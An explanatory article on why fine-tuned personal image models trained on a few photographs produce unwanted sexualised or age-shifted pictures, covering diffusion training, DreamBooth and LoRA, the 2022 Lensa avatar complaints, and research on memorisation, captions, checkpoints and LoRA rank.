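# Overtraining and concept bleed in personal image models: unwanted sexualised and age-shifted outputs

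## How a personal image model is made

A personal image model is a text-to-image generator that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small set of photographs of one person so that it can generate images of that person in new scenes. Fine-tuning starts with a base model, a general-purpose generator that a company or laboratory has already trained on a very large collection of captioned images.

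Fine-tuning usually changes more than its user wants. The tuned model can draw differently even when a prompt has nothing to do with the person. Some of its pictures are sexualised or show someone of the wrong apparent age (the age a viewer would assign), though nobody asked for either. Any explanation has to start from the error that training reduces and the numbers inside the model that the tuning method can change.

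### Learning to remove noise

The generators in question are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. The classic training recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It takes a training image x_0 and mixes it with random noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

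The quantity ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so x_t runs from a nearly clean picture to nearly pure static. In the 1,000-step schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the image at step 500 has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of about 0.96. A neural network receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it. For a generator that takes prompts, the training loss, which is the error that training pushes down, is

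E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the picture, and ε_θ(x_t, c, t) is the network's estimate of that noise, based on the noisy picture x_t, the caption c in numerical form, and the step t. The subscript θ stands for the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The double bars with the square mean the squared difference between the noise and the estimate, summed over every position in the picture. E means the average over training images with their captions, random draws of noise, and random steps.

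Ho and colleagues' model did not use captions. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) added them in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* and moved the procedure into a compressed space. A separate network first shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers, and the noise is added to that grid. Training this way takes far less computation. Stable Diffusion, the open model family behind much of the research on personal models, uses this design.

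The process runs in reverse to make a new picture. It starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

This loss measures only how well the network recovers the noise in the images it is given, and no part of it refers to identity, age or decency. At heavily noised steps, x_t carries little information about the original picture, so the network can lower its error only by relying on what the training images and captions make likely. Ho and colleagues found that their plain squared error, which weights these steps more heavily than the exact statistical bound does, improved the usual quality score on a standard benchmark of small images from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). Much of what the network learns is therefore a set of expectations about what pictures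 look like, and a dozen photographs of one person can shift those expectations.

### How the prompt steers the picture

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and processes the vectors together to give c. The image network then reads c through layers of cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

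Each position in the picture has a query, which is a row of Q. Each token of the prompt has a key and a value, which are rows of K and V. The product QKᵀ scores how well every position matches every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the average of the tokens' values using those weights.

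Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted the attention weights for a prompt about a bear and a bird, and the positions that became the bear gave more weight to the word "bear". They also started from a picture of a lemon cake and changed the prompt to other kinds of cake. When they held the attention weights fixed, the composition stayed the same. When they kept only the starting noise and let the weights change, the new cake had a completely different structure. The layout of a picture settles in the first few steps of generation, so a small change in the weight given to one word can change the whole layout.

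Q, K and V come from multiplying the picture and the prompt by learned matrices. The same key and value matrices are used for every word, including a newly taught name. If fine-tuning alters those matrices to teach the model one person, it also changes how the model processes "kitchen" and "bicycle", though perhaps only slightly.

### Tuning on a few photographs

A typical personal model starts from 5 to 20 photographs, and the original research used fewer. Fine-tuning continues the base model's training on these photographs with the same kind of loss, and each photograph needs a caption.

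The caption contains a trigger word, a rare word that will stand for the person in later prompts, and usually a class word beside it, such as "woman" or "person". In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) explain that an ordinary English word makes a poor trigger because training first has to undo its existing meaning. A random string of letters is hardly better, because the text encoder may split it into single letters that have strong associations. They therefore searched the encoder's vocabulary for tokens with as little prior meaning as possible.

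Unlike the trigger word, the class word lets the model apply what it has already learned about a category to the new subject, including how it looks from behind. Ruiz and colleagues tested this on five subjects, scoring how closely the generated pictures resembled real photographs of the subject. The score was 0.744 with the right class word, 0.454 with a wrong one, and 0.303 with none. A backpack captioned as a "can" sometimes came out cylindrical. The class word is therefore useful, but whenever training changes what the model associates with the trigger word, it also changes what the model associates with a general word.

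The rest of the caption also affects what the model associates with the trigger word. Suppose ten photographs show a brass lamp, always on the same green desk. If every caption contains only the trigger word and "lamp", the desk appears with the trigger word as often as the lamp does, and nothing in the loss pushes the model to separate them. If the captions also mention the desk, the model can associate it with those words instead. In *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) applied this principle by running an automatic tagger over each image, deleting the tags that described the subject, and putting the remaining tags after the trigger word. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux models, follows the same principle in its guide *FLUX.2 Klein Training*.

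Training then proceeds in steps. At each step, the software picks one or a few photographs, adds fresh noise at a random level, compares the network's estimate with the correct value, and adjusts the trainable weights slightly to reduce the error. Because there are so few photographs, each is used many times. A run of 1,000 steps on ten photographs, one per step, uses each one 100 times.

During training, the software can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. They are useful because the last one is not always the best. Yeh and colleagues saved three in each run and found that later checkpoints generally produced images that resembled the subject more closely but followed prompts less well and were less varied.

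### What textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA change

Of the methods, textual inversion changes the least of the base model. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) froze the text encoder and the image network and trained only the vector of one new word, using three to five images. They started with the vector of a plain description such as "cat" and adjusted it using the usual noise loss. A prompt without the new word gives exactly the picture the base model would have given, because every number involved is unchanged, and this makes textual inversion the safest of the methods in this respect.

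Textual inversion is weak at likeness because its single vector can only point to something the frozen network can already draw. DreamBooth, developed by Ruiz and colleagues, fine-tunes the network itself to tie a rare word to one subject. In their comparison on Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth scored 0.668 for resemblance to the subject and textual inversion scored 0.569, while real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 against each other. Participants in their user study preferred DreamBooth's likeness in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22%. Ruiz and colleagues were testing their own method. Their 30 subjects were objects and pets, so the results do not measure how well either method captures a human face.

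Accounts differ on how much of the network DreamBooth alters. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) describes it as tuning only the cross-attention layers. The original DreamBooth paper reports that tuning all layers gave the best likeness, and that problems with word meanings begin in the layers that process the text. After tuning, every prompt runs through altered weights, whether or not it contains the trigger word.

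LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and others soon carried it over to image generators. For a weight matrix W the tuned version is

W' = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. (Hu and colleagues swap the letters and write BA.) One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so at the first step W' equals W and the tuned model is still the base model.

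*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A square matrix of width 4,096 holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values instead, or one for every 256 weights.

A LoRA is small, but its effect can be large and can extend beyond the person it was trained on. When an input passes through AB, the matrix B reduces its 4,096 numbers to 8, and A then expands those 8 into 4,096 outputs. Any input that produces a nonzero value in at least one of the 8 gets a correction, and this can happen with words that never appeared in the captions. The stored copy of W stays frozen, but the network computes with W' while the LoRA is active. Subtracting AB restores the base model exactly, whereas full fine-tuning overwrites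 the old weights, so the user needs to have kept a copy to restore them.

Sources seem to disagree on which method is the most popular. *Fragile by Design* (2025) names DreamBooth and notes that many consumer apps, such as avatar apps, have adopted it, while *FreeFuse* (2025) calls LoRA the most widely used solution. Both can be right, because DreamBooth is a way of pairing photographs with a trigger word and a class word, LoRA is a way of choosing which numbers to train, and many personal models combine them.

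### Overtraining, concept bleed and language drift

Overtraining means training a model on a few images for so long that it reproduces them and loses variety. A model overtrained on photographs of one dog keeps generating the dog in the pose and on the rug from those photographs, even when the prompt specifies a beach.

Concept bleed occurs when a newly learned concept, or something associated with it, appears in images whose prompts do not mention it. For example, a model tuned on images of a brass lamp might add brass taps and the lamp's yellow light when prompted for an empty kitchen.

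In language drift, a word loses its general meaning. If "dog" has come to mean one spotted terrier, a prompt for "a dog" keeps producing that terrier.

These problems overlap in practice, and the unrequested terrier is an example of both bleed and drift. The prompt helps to tell them apart. Overtraining appears when the prompt contains the trigger word, language drift when it contains the class word without the trigger word, and the clearest cases of concept bleed when it contains neither. Yeh and colleagues divide test prompts in much the same way, but they left prompts without the trigger word out of their experiments. Ruiz and colleagues, who believed they were the first to find language drift in diffusion models, proposed to counter it with prior preservation, which means training on general images of the class alongside the subject's photographs.

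### The models people tune in 2026

People tune open models, whose weights anyone can download. For some years these were mostly versions of Stable Diffusion. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 15,349 reasonably well-used variants of two model families on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. Of these, 10,991 derived from Stable Diffusion and 4,358 from Flux, which was released only in August 2024. The search used only those two names, so the count leaves out other families. It also includes variants of every kind, not just models of people.

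The choice of base models has widened since. *Dream machine* (2026), a survey of creative tools, lists LoRAs for FLUX.2 [klein] and a commercial trainer for Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image. Black Forest Labs says its FLUX.2 [klein] base models are suitable for learning specific characters or people, and calls LoRA the most popular way to do it. One of these models has 4 billion weights and runs on a good home graphics card, according to the company's *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*. *RT-Lynx* (2026) puts Z-Image at about 6 billion weights and FLUX.1 at about 12 billion.

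The newer models differ from Stable Diffusion in ways that are relevant to the evidence. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version with a second text encoder and an image network three times the size of its predecessors', but it kept the older design, a convolutional network called a U-Net with cross-attention to the prompt. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image as transformers that process text and image together. In FLUX.1, joint attention over words and image patches replaces separate cross-attention layers.

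Most of these newer models also train by flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from noise towards the image instead of the noise itself. There is good reason to expect the same faults, because the error is still a squared difference averaged over the training pictures, and a LoRA still adds AB to matrices that every prompt shares. But Yeh and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Ruiz and colleagues on Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. Separate measurements are needed to establish how strongly a 2026 transformer bleeds or drifts after tuning on one person.

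## What users of avatar apps reported

The first personal models to reach a mass audience came from Lensa, a photo-editing phone app that Prisma Labs launched in 2018. In late November 2022 the company added Magic Avatars, a feature that turned a customer's selfies into portraits of them as an astronaut, a fairy princess or an anime character. More than 17 million people downloaded Lensa within weeks, according to the Wall Street Journal article *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm* (O'Brien, 2022). By early December some customers, mostly women, were complaining of nude or revealing portraits they had not asked for. A few also complained of portraits that looked too young.

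### From selfies to avatars

Customers uploaded 10 to 20 photographs, chose "male", "female" or "other", and paid $3.99 for 50 avatars, $5.99 for 100 or $7.99 for 200. The avatars came in ready-made styles, so customers did not write prompts. The app advised them to vary the angles, outfits and expressions, use photographs from different days, and keep other people out of the frame.

According to Prisma Labs' Q&A page, *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained*, the company retrained a copy of Stable Diffusion on the customer's photographs for each order, which took about 10 minutes on average. It used that copy to generate the avatars, then deleted both the copy and the photographs. If the customer ordered again, the company started from a fresh copy.

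Each copy took up 4 gigabytes, which suggests Prisma Labs stored a whole model rather than a small LoRA file. Ars Technica's *Lensa AI app causes a stir with sexy “Magic Avatar” images* (2022) described the training method as looking similar to DreamBooth. Prisma Labs' page does not give the number of training steps, the captions or the prompts behind each style.

### Sexualised and younger-looking portraits

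Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, gave the most precise count. Of the 100 avatars she ordered, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in very revealing clothes and sexualised poses. Heikkilä, who has Asian heritage, could not recognise herself in the portraits, which showed generic Asian women who looked like anime or video-game characters.

A colleague with Chinese heritage had similar results. A white female colleague got far fewer sexualised pictures, with only a couple of nudes. This one person's order is the main evidence that the effect was smaller for white women.

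Heikkilä also told the app she was male. The new avatars were more realistic and mostly clothed, though some were still nude or in sexualised poses. Several wore a white coat like a chef's or a doctor's. In a follow-up newsletter for MIT Technology Review (2022), she guessed that the male option applied a different set of prompts.

*The Learning Perv*, Grant's article for the news site dot.LA, describes nearly 1,000 avatars. Nudity appeared under both the male and female settings, and Grant thought it became more common over one weekend. Prisma Labs denied any increase. Each order began with a fresh copy of the model, so Grant's earlier orders could not have affected later ones. If nudity did become more common, the cause must have been different photographs, a change in the company's settings, or chance.

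A technology executive told O'Brien that she had placed three orders and received 350 images. She changed the photographs each time to find out why the avatars were sexualised, and one set showed only her face. She was fully clothed in all the photographs, but a number of the avatars were topless and most exaggerated her figure. O'Brien does not give separate results for each order, so readers cannot compare the face-only set with the others.

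Complaints about apparent age were rarer and vaguer. An actress in Chicago was pleased with the 100 avatars she got from ten headshots. She then submitted 15 more photographs, including full-body shots, and several of the new avatars had childlike features. Others had distorted limbs, a thinner face, or lighter skin and eyes. In *Lensa AI portrait app may be using old beauty standards*, Chiriguayo and Ta interviewed a Guardian writer who had uploaded pictures of well-known women from history, most of them middle-aged in the photographs. The avatars looked much younger. Neither account gives the number of younger-looking avatars or an independent estimate of their ages.

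According to Polygon's *Lensa’s viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022), a Wired writer who submitted her childhood photographs also received sexualised results, although Lensa's rules allowed only photographs of adults.

### Orders with few or no such images

Other journalists had milder results. Artnet News described a fair amount of cleavage and one topless picture. Polygon's reporter, who is Taiwanese and white, uploaded 19 photographs and received 100 avatars. One showed unexpected cleavage, and none were nude. Ars Technica ordered avatars of a woman and a man from 15 photographs each, and found nothing obviously sexualised in the woman's set.

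Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between Heikkilä's order and Polygon's. If every avatar independently had a 16% chance of being topless, the probability of getting none in 100 would be 0.84 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100 million. The true probability would be higher because avatars in the same style presumably shared a prompt and so were not fully independent, but something about the two orders probably still differed.

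Timing may explain the different results. Polygon and Ars Technica both ran their tests on 13 December, the day after Heikkilä's article appeared and the same day Prisma Labs announced changes to the app. Ars Technica thought the changes might already be working. It also suggested that results could vary between women, depending on how closely a woman's face resembled photographs of an actress or model in Stable Diffusion's training data. Nobody tested this idea, but it would help explain why two customers who followed the same instructions could get such different pictures.

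### Prisma Labs' explanation and changes

Prisma Labs blamed the base model's training data. It told Polygon that Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered internet pictures, so neither Prisma Labs nor Stability AI, the model's developer, could have consciously applied a bias. "Essentially, AI is holding a mirror to our society," it added. The company told customers who asked why women got sexualised results that this happened occasionally "across all gender categories, although in different ways" (Guinness, *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits*). As examples, a spokesperson sent Grant images of shirtless, muscular men.

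A spokesperson also told O'Brien that the results "highly depend on the quality of inputs", which moves part of the blame from the internet to the customer's photographs. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the executive's clothed pictures, unless "quality" means something other than the photographs' content. The company responded to the Wired writer's findings by saying that she had deliberately broken its terms of use.

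Heikkilä's article suggests that Prisma Labs could have done more about the problem. Stability AI had released the original model with a safety filter, which Lensa did not appear to have used. Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied bias in image generators, pointed out that people choose the data, build the model and decide whether to reduce its biases.

The changes of 13 December support Steed's point. Prisma Labs said it had adjusted several parameters of the app's Stable Diffusion model to make nude avatars less likely, and had added a second layer that blurred any remaining nudity. It did this within weeks of the launch, so the frequency of such pictures was at least partly under its control. But without rates from before and after, outsiders cannot tell how much either change achieved.

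### How the press explained the images

Miltner (2024) studied press coverage of the affair in *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*, a title taken from a version of the company's statement. She searched a news database for English-language articles published between November 2022 and July 2023, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and followed links to find more. She then read the resulting 135 articles and sorted them by theme. Sixty-three (47%) discussed biased content, including sexualised images, and 56% discussed the use of artists' work and customers' photographs as data.

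The 63 articles are not 63 independent cases. Miltner found that a handful of pieces in American technology publications, Heikkilä's among them, supplied most of the topics for the critical coverage, and that other outlets linked to them repeatedly. (Her paper swaps Heikkilä's two figures, giving 14 topless and 16 revealing. The total of 30 is the same.)

Miltner's main argument is that the coverage blamed the sexualised images almost entirely on Stable Diffusion and the internet data it was trained on, much as Prisma Labs did. In her view, this created a "discourse of inevitability", in which the harm seemed too large to fix and the only advice left for customers was to stop using the app. It also drew attention away from Prisma Labs' own policy and design choices.

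Miltner's study of articles shows how quickly one explanation for the unwanted avatars became standard. It cannot establish their cause, because she did not study the images. Lensa retrained the model for every customer and supplied the prompts, and either step could have changed how often the unwanted pictures appeared.

### Headshot apps since 2023

Business headshots were the next popular use. NPR (2023) found more than a dozen services where customers submitted up to a dozen photographs, then picked sample pictures whose style they wanted copied.

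The app Remini drew complaints much like those about Lensa. The Daily Dot reported that an artist submitted photographs of herself fully clothed and received "professional" headshots that all had revealing necklines. The Mary Sue described a man whose skin came out noticeably lighter. Business Insider's coverage included several people who said the app had made them thinner, one of whom thought it had taken off 80 to 100 pounds.

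According to The Mary Sue, Remini users combined their selfies with a model photo, such as one of a person in a business suit. A neckline or body shape in the results could therefore have come from that photo rather than from a fault in how the app learned the user's face.

In early 2024 a journalist at GZERO Media tried two headshot services, Aragon.ai and Try It On, and laughed at how glamorous the results were. This complaint is much milder, but it is also about a change that nobody had requested.

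Such products were still on sale in 2026. Magic Studio offers 50 headshots from a system that learns a customer's face from about ten photographs, and Prisma Labs still advertises avatars in *Lensa AI*'s listing in Apple's App Store. When a headshot does not look like the customer, Magic Studio usually blames the photographs, for example because there were too few or they were all taken from one angle. The complaints of 2022 to 2024 are weak evidence of how often today's versions go wrong, since the base models and filters may have changed.

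### Overtraining or a biased base model?

Lensa's customers saw only the tuned model's pictures, so Heikkilä's count doesn't show how much the tuning contributed. To find out, someone would have had to run the same prompts through the untuned model, with a class word such as "woman" in place of the trigger word, and count again. If the untuned model had given 28 sexualised pictures in 100, the base model would account for almost all of Heikkilä's 30. If it had given 3, most of the effect would have come from the tuning or from an interaction between the two.

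An overtrained model repeats its training pictures, and the executive's uploaded photographs showed her clothed, so repetition alone would have produced clothed images. The nudity therefore had to draw on something the base model had already learned. Close-up selfies contain almost no information about the rest of the body, which left the model to fill in much of it.

This clue is evidence about where the content came from, but not about how often tuning brought it out. Ten minutes of training on one woman's face might have made sexualised pictures more common by changing what the model associated with "woman", or it might have made them less common. Heikkilä's unrecognisable avatars suggest that her model had learned her face weakly and produced a stereotype instead, which looks more like too little training than too much. But a poor likeness can have other causes, including a style prompt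 strong enough to override the face.

The missing settings matter for the same reason. Overtraining would be more plausible if the training ran for a large number of steps, and drift in the class word would be less likely if it used prior preservation. Without the captions, nobody can tell whether Prisma Labs used a class word, or whether it used a different one for customers who chose "male".

Even the comparison between the male and female settings does not clearly isolate the effect of the setting. Each order trained a new copy of the model, so Heikkilä's second order may have changed the training as well as the prompts. The same problem affects the actress's two sets of avatars, which differed in the trained copy and the random noise from which each picture began, as well as in the photographs.

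The reports also don't give a rate for Lensa's customers as a whole. People had more reason to post shocking or funny results, and journalists to write about them. Heikkilä's figure of 30 in 100 comes from one person's order, and nobody drew a random sample of customers.

Nobody outside the company could fill these gaps afterwards, because Prisma Labs deleted each tuned model after delivering the avatars. If a customer uploaded the same photographs again after 13 December, the company would have trained a new model with different settings.

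## Overtraining on a small set of photographs

The Lensa reports don't show whether ten minutes of training was too much for 10 to 20 selfies. Researchers have since measured how long a diffusion model can train on a set of images before it starts to copy them. In most of their experiments, that time grew in proportion to the number of images, so personal models, which train on only a few, should start copying sooner. Other faults usually appear well before a model copies a whole photograph.

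### Why a model generalises before it memorises

A diffusion model that reduced its training loss as far as possible would only reproduce its training images. Suppose n images, x_1 to x_n, share one caption. Given a noisy picture x_t, the guess at the clean picture with the lowest average error is

x̂_0 = w_1 · x_1 + … + w_n · x_n

Each weight w_i is proportional to exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_i‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)), and the weights add up to 1. The best guess is therefore a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy picture. Near the end of generation, 1 − ᾱ_t is close to zero, so the closest image gets almost all the weight and the result is a copy of it.

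A network takes a long time to memorise individual training images. It first fits broad patterns, such as where the eyes sit in a face, which it learns from every image in the set. It can learn the details of a particular image only from that image, which accounts for just 1/n of the loss in a set of n images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, derived the training times mathematically for a simplified learner. The time it needs to fit the broad patterns does not depend on n, but the time it needs to fit the details of single images grows at least in proportion to n.

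They also showed the two phases in full-sized networks. They trained two networks on 2,048 celebrity faces each, with no images in common, and gave both the same starting noise. At first the networks produced nearly identical faces. Later the outputs drifted apart as each network's faces moved closer to its own training set.

### Twenty images against 2,000

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured the two phases in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained networks from scratch on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces, shrunk to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

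The models generated good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies of training images appeared after about 300 steps per image in the set. With 1,024 training images, 0% of the generated faces were copies at 190,000 steps, and 47.2% were copies at 1.62 million steps.

Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in networks with about half a billion weights, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they fitted the rule to sets of 2,048 images or fewer, it predicted the onset of copying for 16,384 images to within 12% of the measured value.

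The network needs 100,000 steps before it can generate good faces. At 300 steps per image, copying would begin after 600,000 steps with 2,000 images, leaving 500,000 steps in which the network could generate good new faces. With 20 images, copying would begin after 6,000 steps, 94,000 steps before the network could generate a good face. Copying and good faces would begin at the same time with about 330 images. The figure for 20 images is an extrapolation, since the smallest set in the experiment had 128.

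Training a personal model for 1,500 steps on 15 photographs, with one photograph per step, uses each photograph 100 times. The same run on 2,000 images would end before using every image once.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that repetition itself does not explain the delay before copies appear. In one test, on sets of 128 to 512 faces, they used the whole set at every step, so after a given number of steps every network had been trained on each of its images the same number of times. The larger sets still took proportionally longer to produce copies.

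Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the effect of set size but got a different result for repetition. In their runs, the number of steps before memorising began was inversely proportional to the batch size (the number of images per step), as one would expect if the number of times each photograph is used did matter. The disagreement is unresolved. It makes no difference to someone who trains on one photograph at a time, because steps per photograph and uses per photograph are then equal. But if Marion and Wu are right, doubling the batch size halves the safe number of steps.

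### Starting from a trained model

The figure of 300 steps per image does not apply to personal models. Bonnaire and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with a basic optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). In a side experiment on artificial data, training with Adam, a more common optimiser, reached both phases in far fewer steps. A personal model also starts from a base model that already draws faces well, so it does not need 100,000 steps to learn this.

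The proportional rule still holds when training starts from a pretrained model, at least for large sets. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on subsets of up to 8,192 images from a captioned collection. Memorisation again began later in proportion to the size of the set. Between step 8,192 and step 262,144, the average similarity between a generated picture and its nearest training image doubled. These sets were hundreds of times larger than a personal one.

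Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on a handful of images and tracked how closely its output resembled them. Resemblance rose quickly, then fell as noisy patterns spread over the pictures, then rose again until the model could produce only its training images. They called the middle phase the corruption stage. It came later and was milder when the model was trained on more images.

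The researchers think a model tuned on a few images loses its general ability to remove noise. In one test, they added a patch of extra noise to a nearly finished picture. The base model cleaned it up, while the tuned model left a visible blemish. In another, they gave both models a blank input with no noise. The base model left it almost unchanged, but models tuned on one or five images turned it into one of their training images.

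Part of the study used five photographs each of 30 celebrities. DreamBooth, at 250 steps per photograph, scored 0.642 for likeness and 0.186 for how well the pictures matched their prompts. LoRA, at 400 steps per photograph, scored 0.602 and 0.216, and its pictures were more varied. DreamBooth therefore produced closer likenesses but followed the prompts less closely. The two runs also differed in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), so the scores are not a clean comparison of the methods.

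Wu and colleagues report evidence against applying the proportional rule strictly to personal models. In a further test on five celebrities, they kept to 250 steps per photograph, varied the number of photographs, and remarked that corruption was generally worse with larger sets. If the rule held strictly, corruption would have stayed about the same. Extra photographs seem to allow more training, but not proportionally more.

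### The signs in order

A model first starts to repeat the pose, clothing and background of its training photographs. The formula for the best guess suggests why. A picture that is almost pure noise matches every training image about equally badly, so the weights are nearly equal and the best guess is close to a plain average of the photographs. Those noisy steps also settle the layout, so a model can reuse the composition of its photographs long before it can reproduce any one of them in detail.

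Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025), in *T-LoRA*, tuned a LoRA on a single image of an object, using different ranges of noise levels. When they trained only on the noisiest fifth of the 1,000 levels, the model quickly memorised the pose and background. Training only on the cleaner half produced the model that followed prompts best, but it lost the object's shape. Leaving out the noisy steps therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the model also learns proportions there.

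Next, parts of the prompt stop affecting the image. A prompt for a beach produces the living room from the photographs, or a requested coat fails to appear. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (Shenaj, Errica and Carta, 2026) reports this in its largest LoRAs, which reproduced the subject but sometimes left out the requested background.

Visible damage appears later, as noisy patterns in the corruption stage. If training continues, the pictures become clean again because the model is now copying the training photographs. Someone who looks only at sharpness could mistake this for a recovery.

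This order comes from combining separate experiments, and the stages can overlap. Automatic scores are a poor guide to the stages. A likeness score compares the output with the training photographs, so it rises when the model copies them, including their backgrounds. Soboleva and colleagues masked out the backgrounds for this reason. Marion and Wu found that two standard measures of picture quality did not distinguish new pictures from copies. A better check is to ask the model for a place, pose and outfit that appear in none of the photographs, then compare the results with the photographs by eye.

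### How constant features join the trigger word

Suppose a man wears the same green jacket in all 15 photographs, and no caption mentions it. The jacket then becomes part of what the trigger word stands for. Over 1,500 training steps, each of his expressions appears about 100 times, while the jacket appears 1,500 times, as often as his face.

This is a separate problem from memorising single photographs, and stopping training early helps much less with it. The model learns the jacket at about the same time as the face, so there may be no checkpoint that has learned the face but not the jacket.

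The same mechanism could produce some of the unwanted pictures that users reported. If most of an adult's photographs come from a beach holiday, swimwear may turn up in an office scene. If all the photographs come from the same year, the person's apparent age is as constant across the set as their face. Both examples are inferences from how training works, and the experiments above did not measure either.

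### Better photographs and captions

Varied photographs address the cause of this. If the man wears the jacket in only three of the 15, the trigger word predicts it poorly and the model is less likely to draw it. Variety matters more here than the number of photographs, because ten frames from one session show ten expressions but only one room and one outfit.

In a more varied set of photographs, some of the person's own features vary too. If the photographs show a man with three different haircuts, and with a beard in only some of them, the model may blend these looks or switch between them. Its pictures may then resemble him without matching how he looks today. A sensible compromise is to use photographs that vary in clothing, place, lighting and pose but show his hair and other personal features as they should appear in the generated pictures.

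When no other photographs are available, captions that name details such as the jacket, the room or the harsh flash can help keep the model from learning them as part of the person. Yeh and colleagues warn that bare captions, such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger word, can give poor results.

If every caption includes both "green jacket" and the trigger word, the captions separate the jacket from the man only imperfectly, because the training set has no example of one without the other. Even a few photographs of him without the jacket help.

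Naming a feature in a caption also makes it optional, which can reduce likeness. If the captions mention the man's glasses, a later prompt that leaves out "glasses" may produce him without them. Captions should therefore omit his permanent features. They can state his age, though, so that later prompts can control it.

### Earlier checkpoints

Stopping early is the most direct remedy for memorised photographs, but it usually weakens the likeness, and a model stopped too early has hardly learned the person at all. Wu and colleagues found that DreamBooth models trained on objects and pets, with one learning rate, were undertrained at about 100 steps per image. For 15 photographs, that would be 1,500 steps, the same as the run in the example above, which shows how narrow the usable range can be.

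The right number of steps varies from run to run. Yeh and colleagues found that, within a reasonable range, a higher learning rate had much the same effect as longer training. In their smallest sets, of 4 to 12 images, nearly every checkpoint from 30 epochs onwards was overtrained. (An epoch is normally one pass through the training set, but they repeated images from small sets several times per epoch.) More training even reduced likeness in those sets, so an earlier checkpoint was both less overtrained and a better likeness.

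The practical method is to save checkpoints throughout the run and test each one with the same prompts and starting noise, so that differences between the pictures come from the training. The best choice is usually the earliest checkpoint with an acceptable likeness.

Researchers also hold some images out of training and track the model's loss on them. When that loss stops falling while the training loss continues to drop, the model has begun to memorise the training images. This is difficult with only 15 photographs, because holding out three removes a fifth of the set and still gives only a noisy estimate of the loss.

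### Lower rank

A LoRA's rank limits how much it can change the base model. Soboleva and colleagues measured the effect on 25 objects and pets, with one training image each:

| LoRA rank | Likeness | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.890 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.897 | 0.249 |
| 16 | 0.900 | 0.243 |
| 32 | 0.901 | 0.238 |
| 64 | 0.901 | 0.232 |

Lowering the rank from 64 to 16 improves prompt match by 0.011 and reduces likeness by only 0.001. Lowering it further to 4 improves prompt match by another 0.007 but reduces likeness by 0.010. The loss of likeness may be greater for people, because viewers notice small errors in a familiar face that a general similarity score may not reflect.

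Shenaj and colleagues found the same trade-off across 29 objects and pets at ranks from 8 to 512. At ranks 8 and 64, a yellow clock and a backpack often came out in the wrong colour. Rank 512 also produced errors, sometimes leaving the numeral 3 off the clock's face. They suspect that the model was using its extra capacity to fit the background.

One experiment suggests the opposite. *Preserving Product Fidelity in Large Scale Image Recontextualization with Diffusion Models* (2025) compared rank 1 and rank 64 models trained on photographs of a desk. The rank 1 model learned the desk in 700 steps and the rank 64 model in 1,800. After 1,800 steps, the rank 1 model had overfitted and sometimes recreated its training images regardless of the prompt, while the rank 64 model still produced varied scenes.

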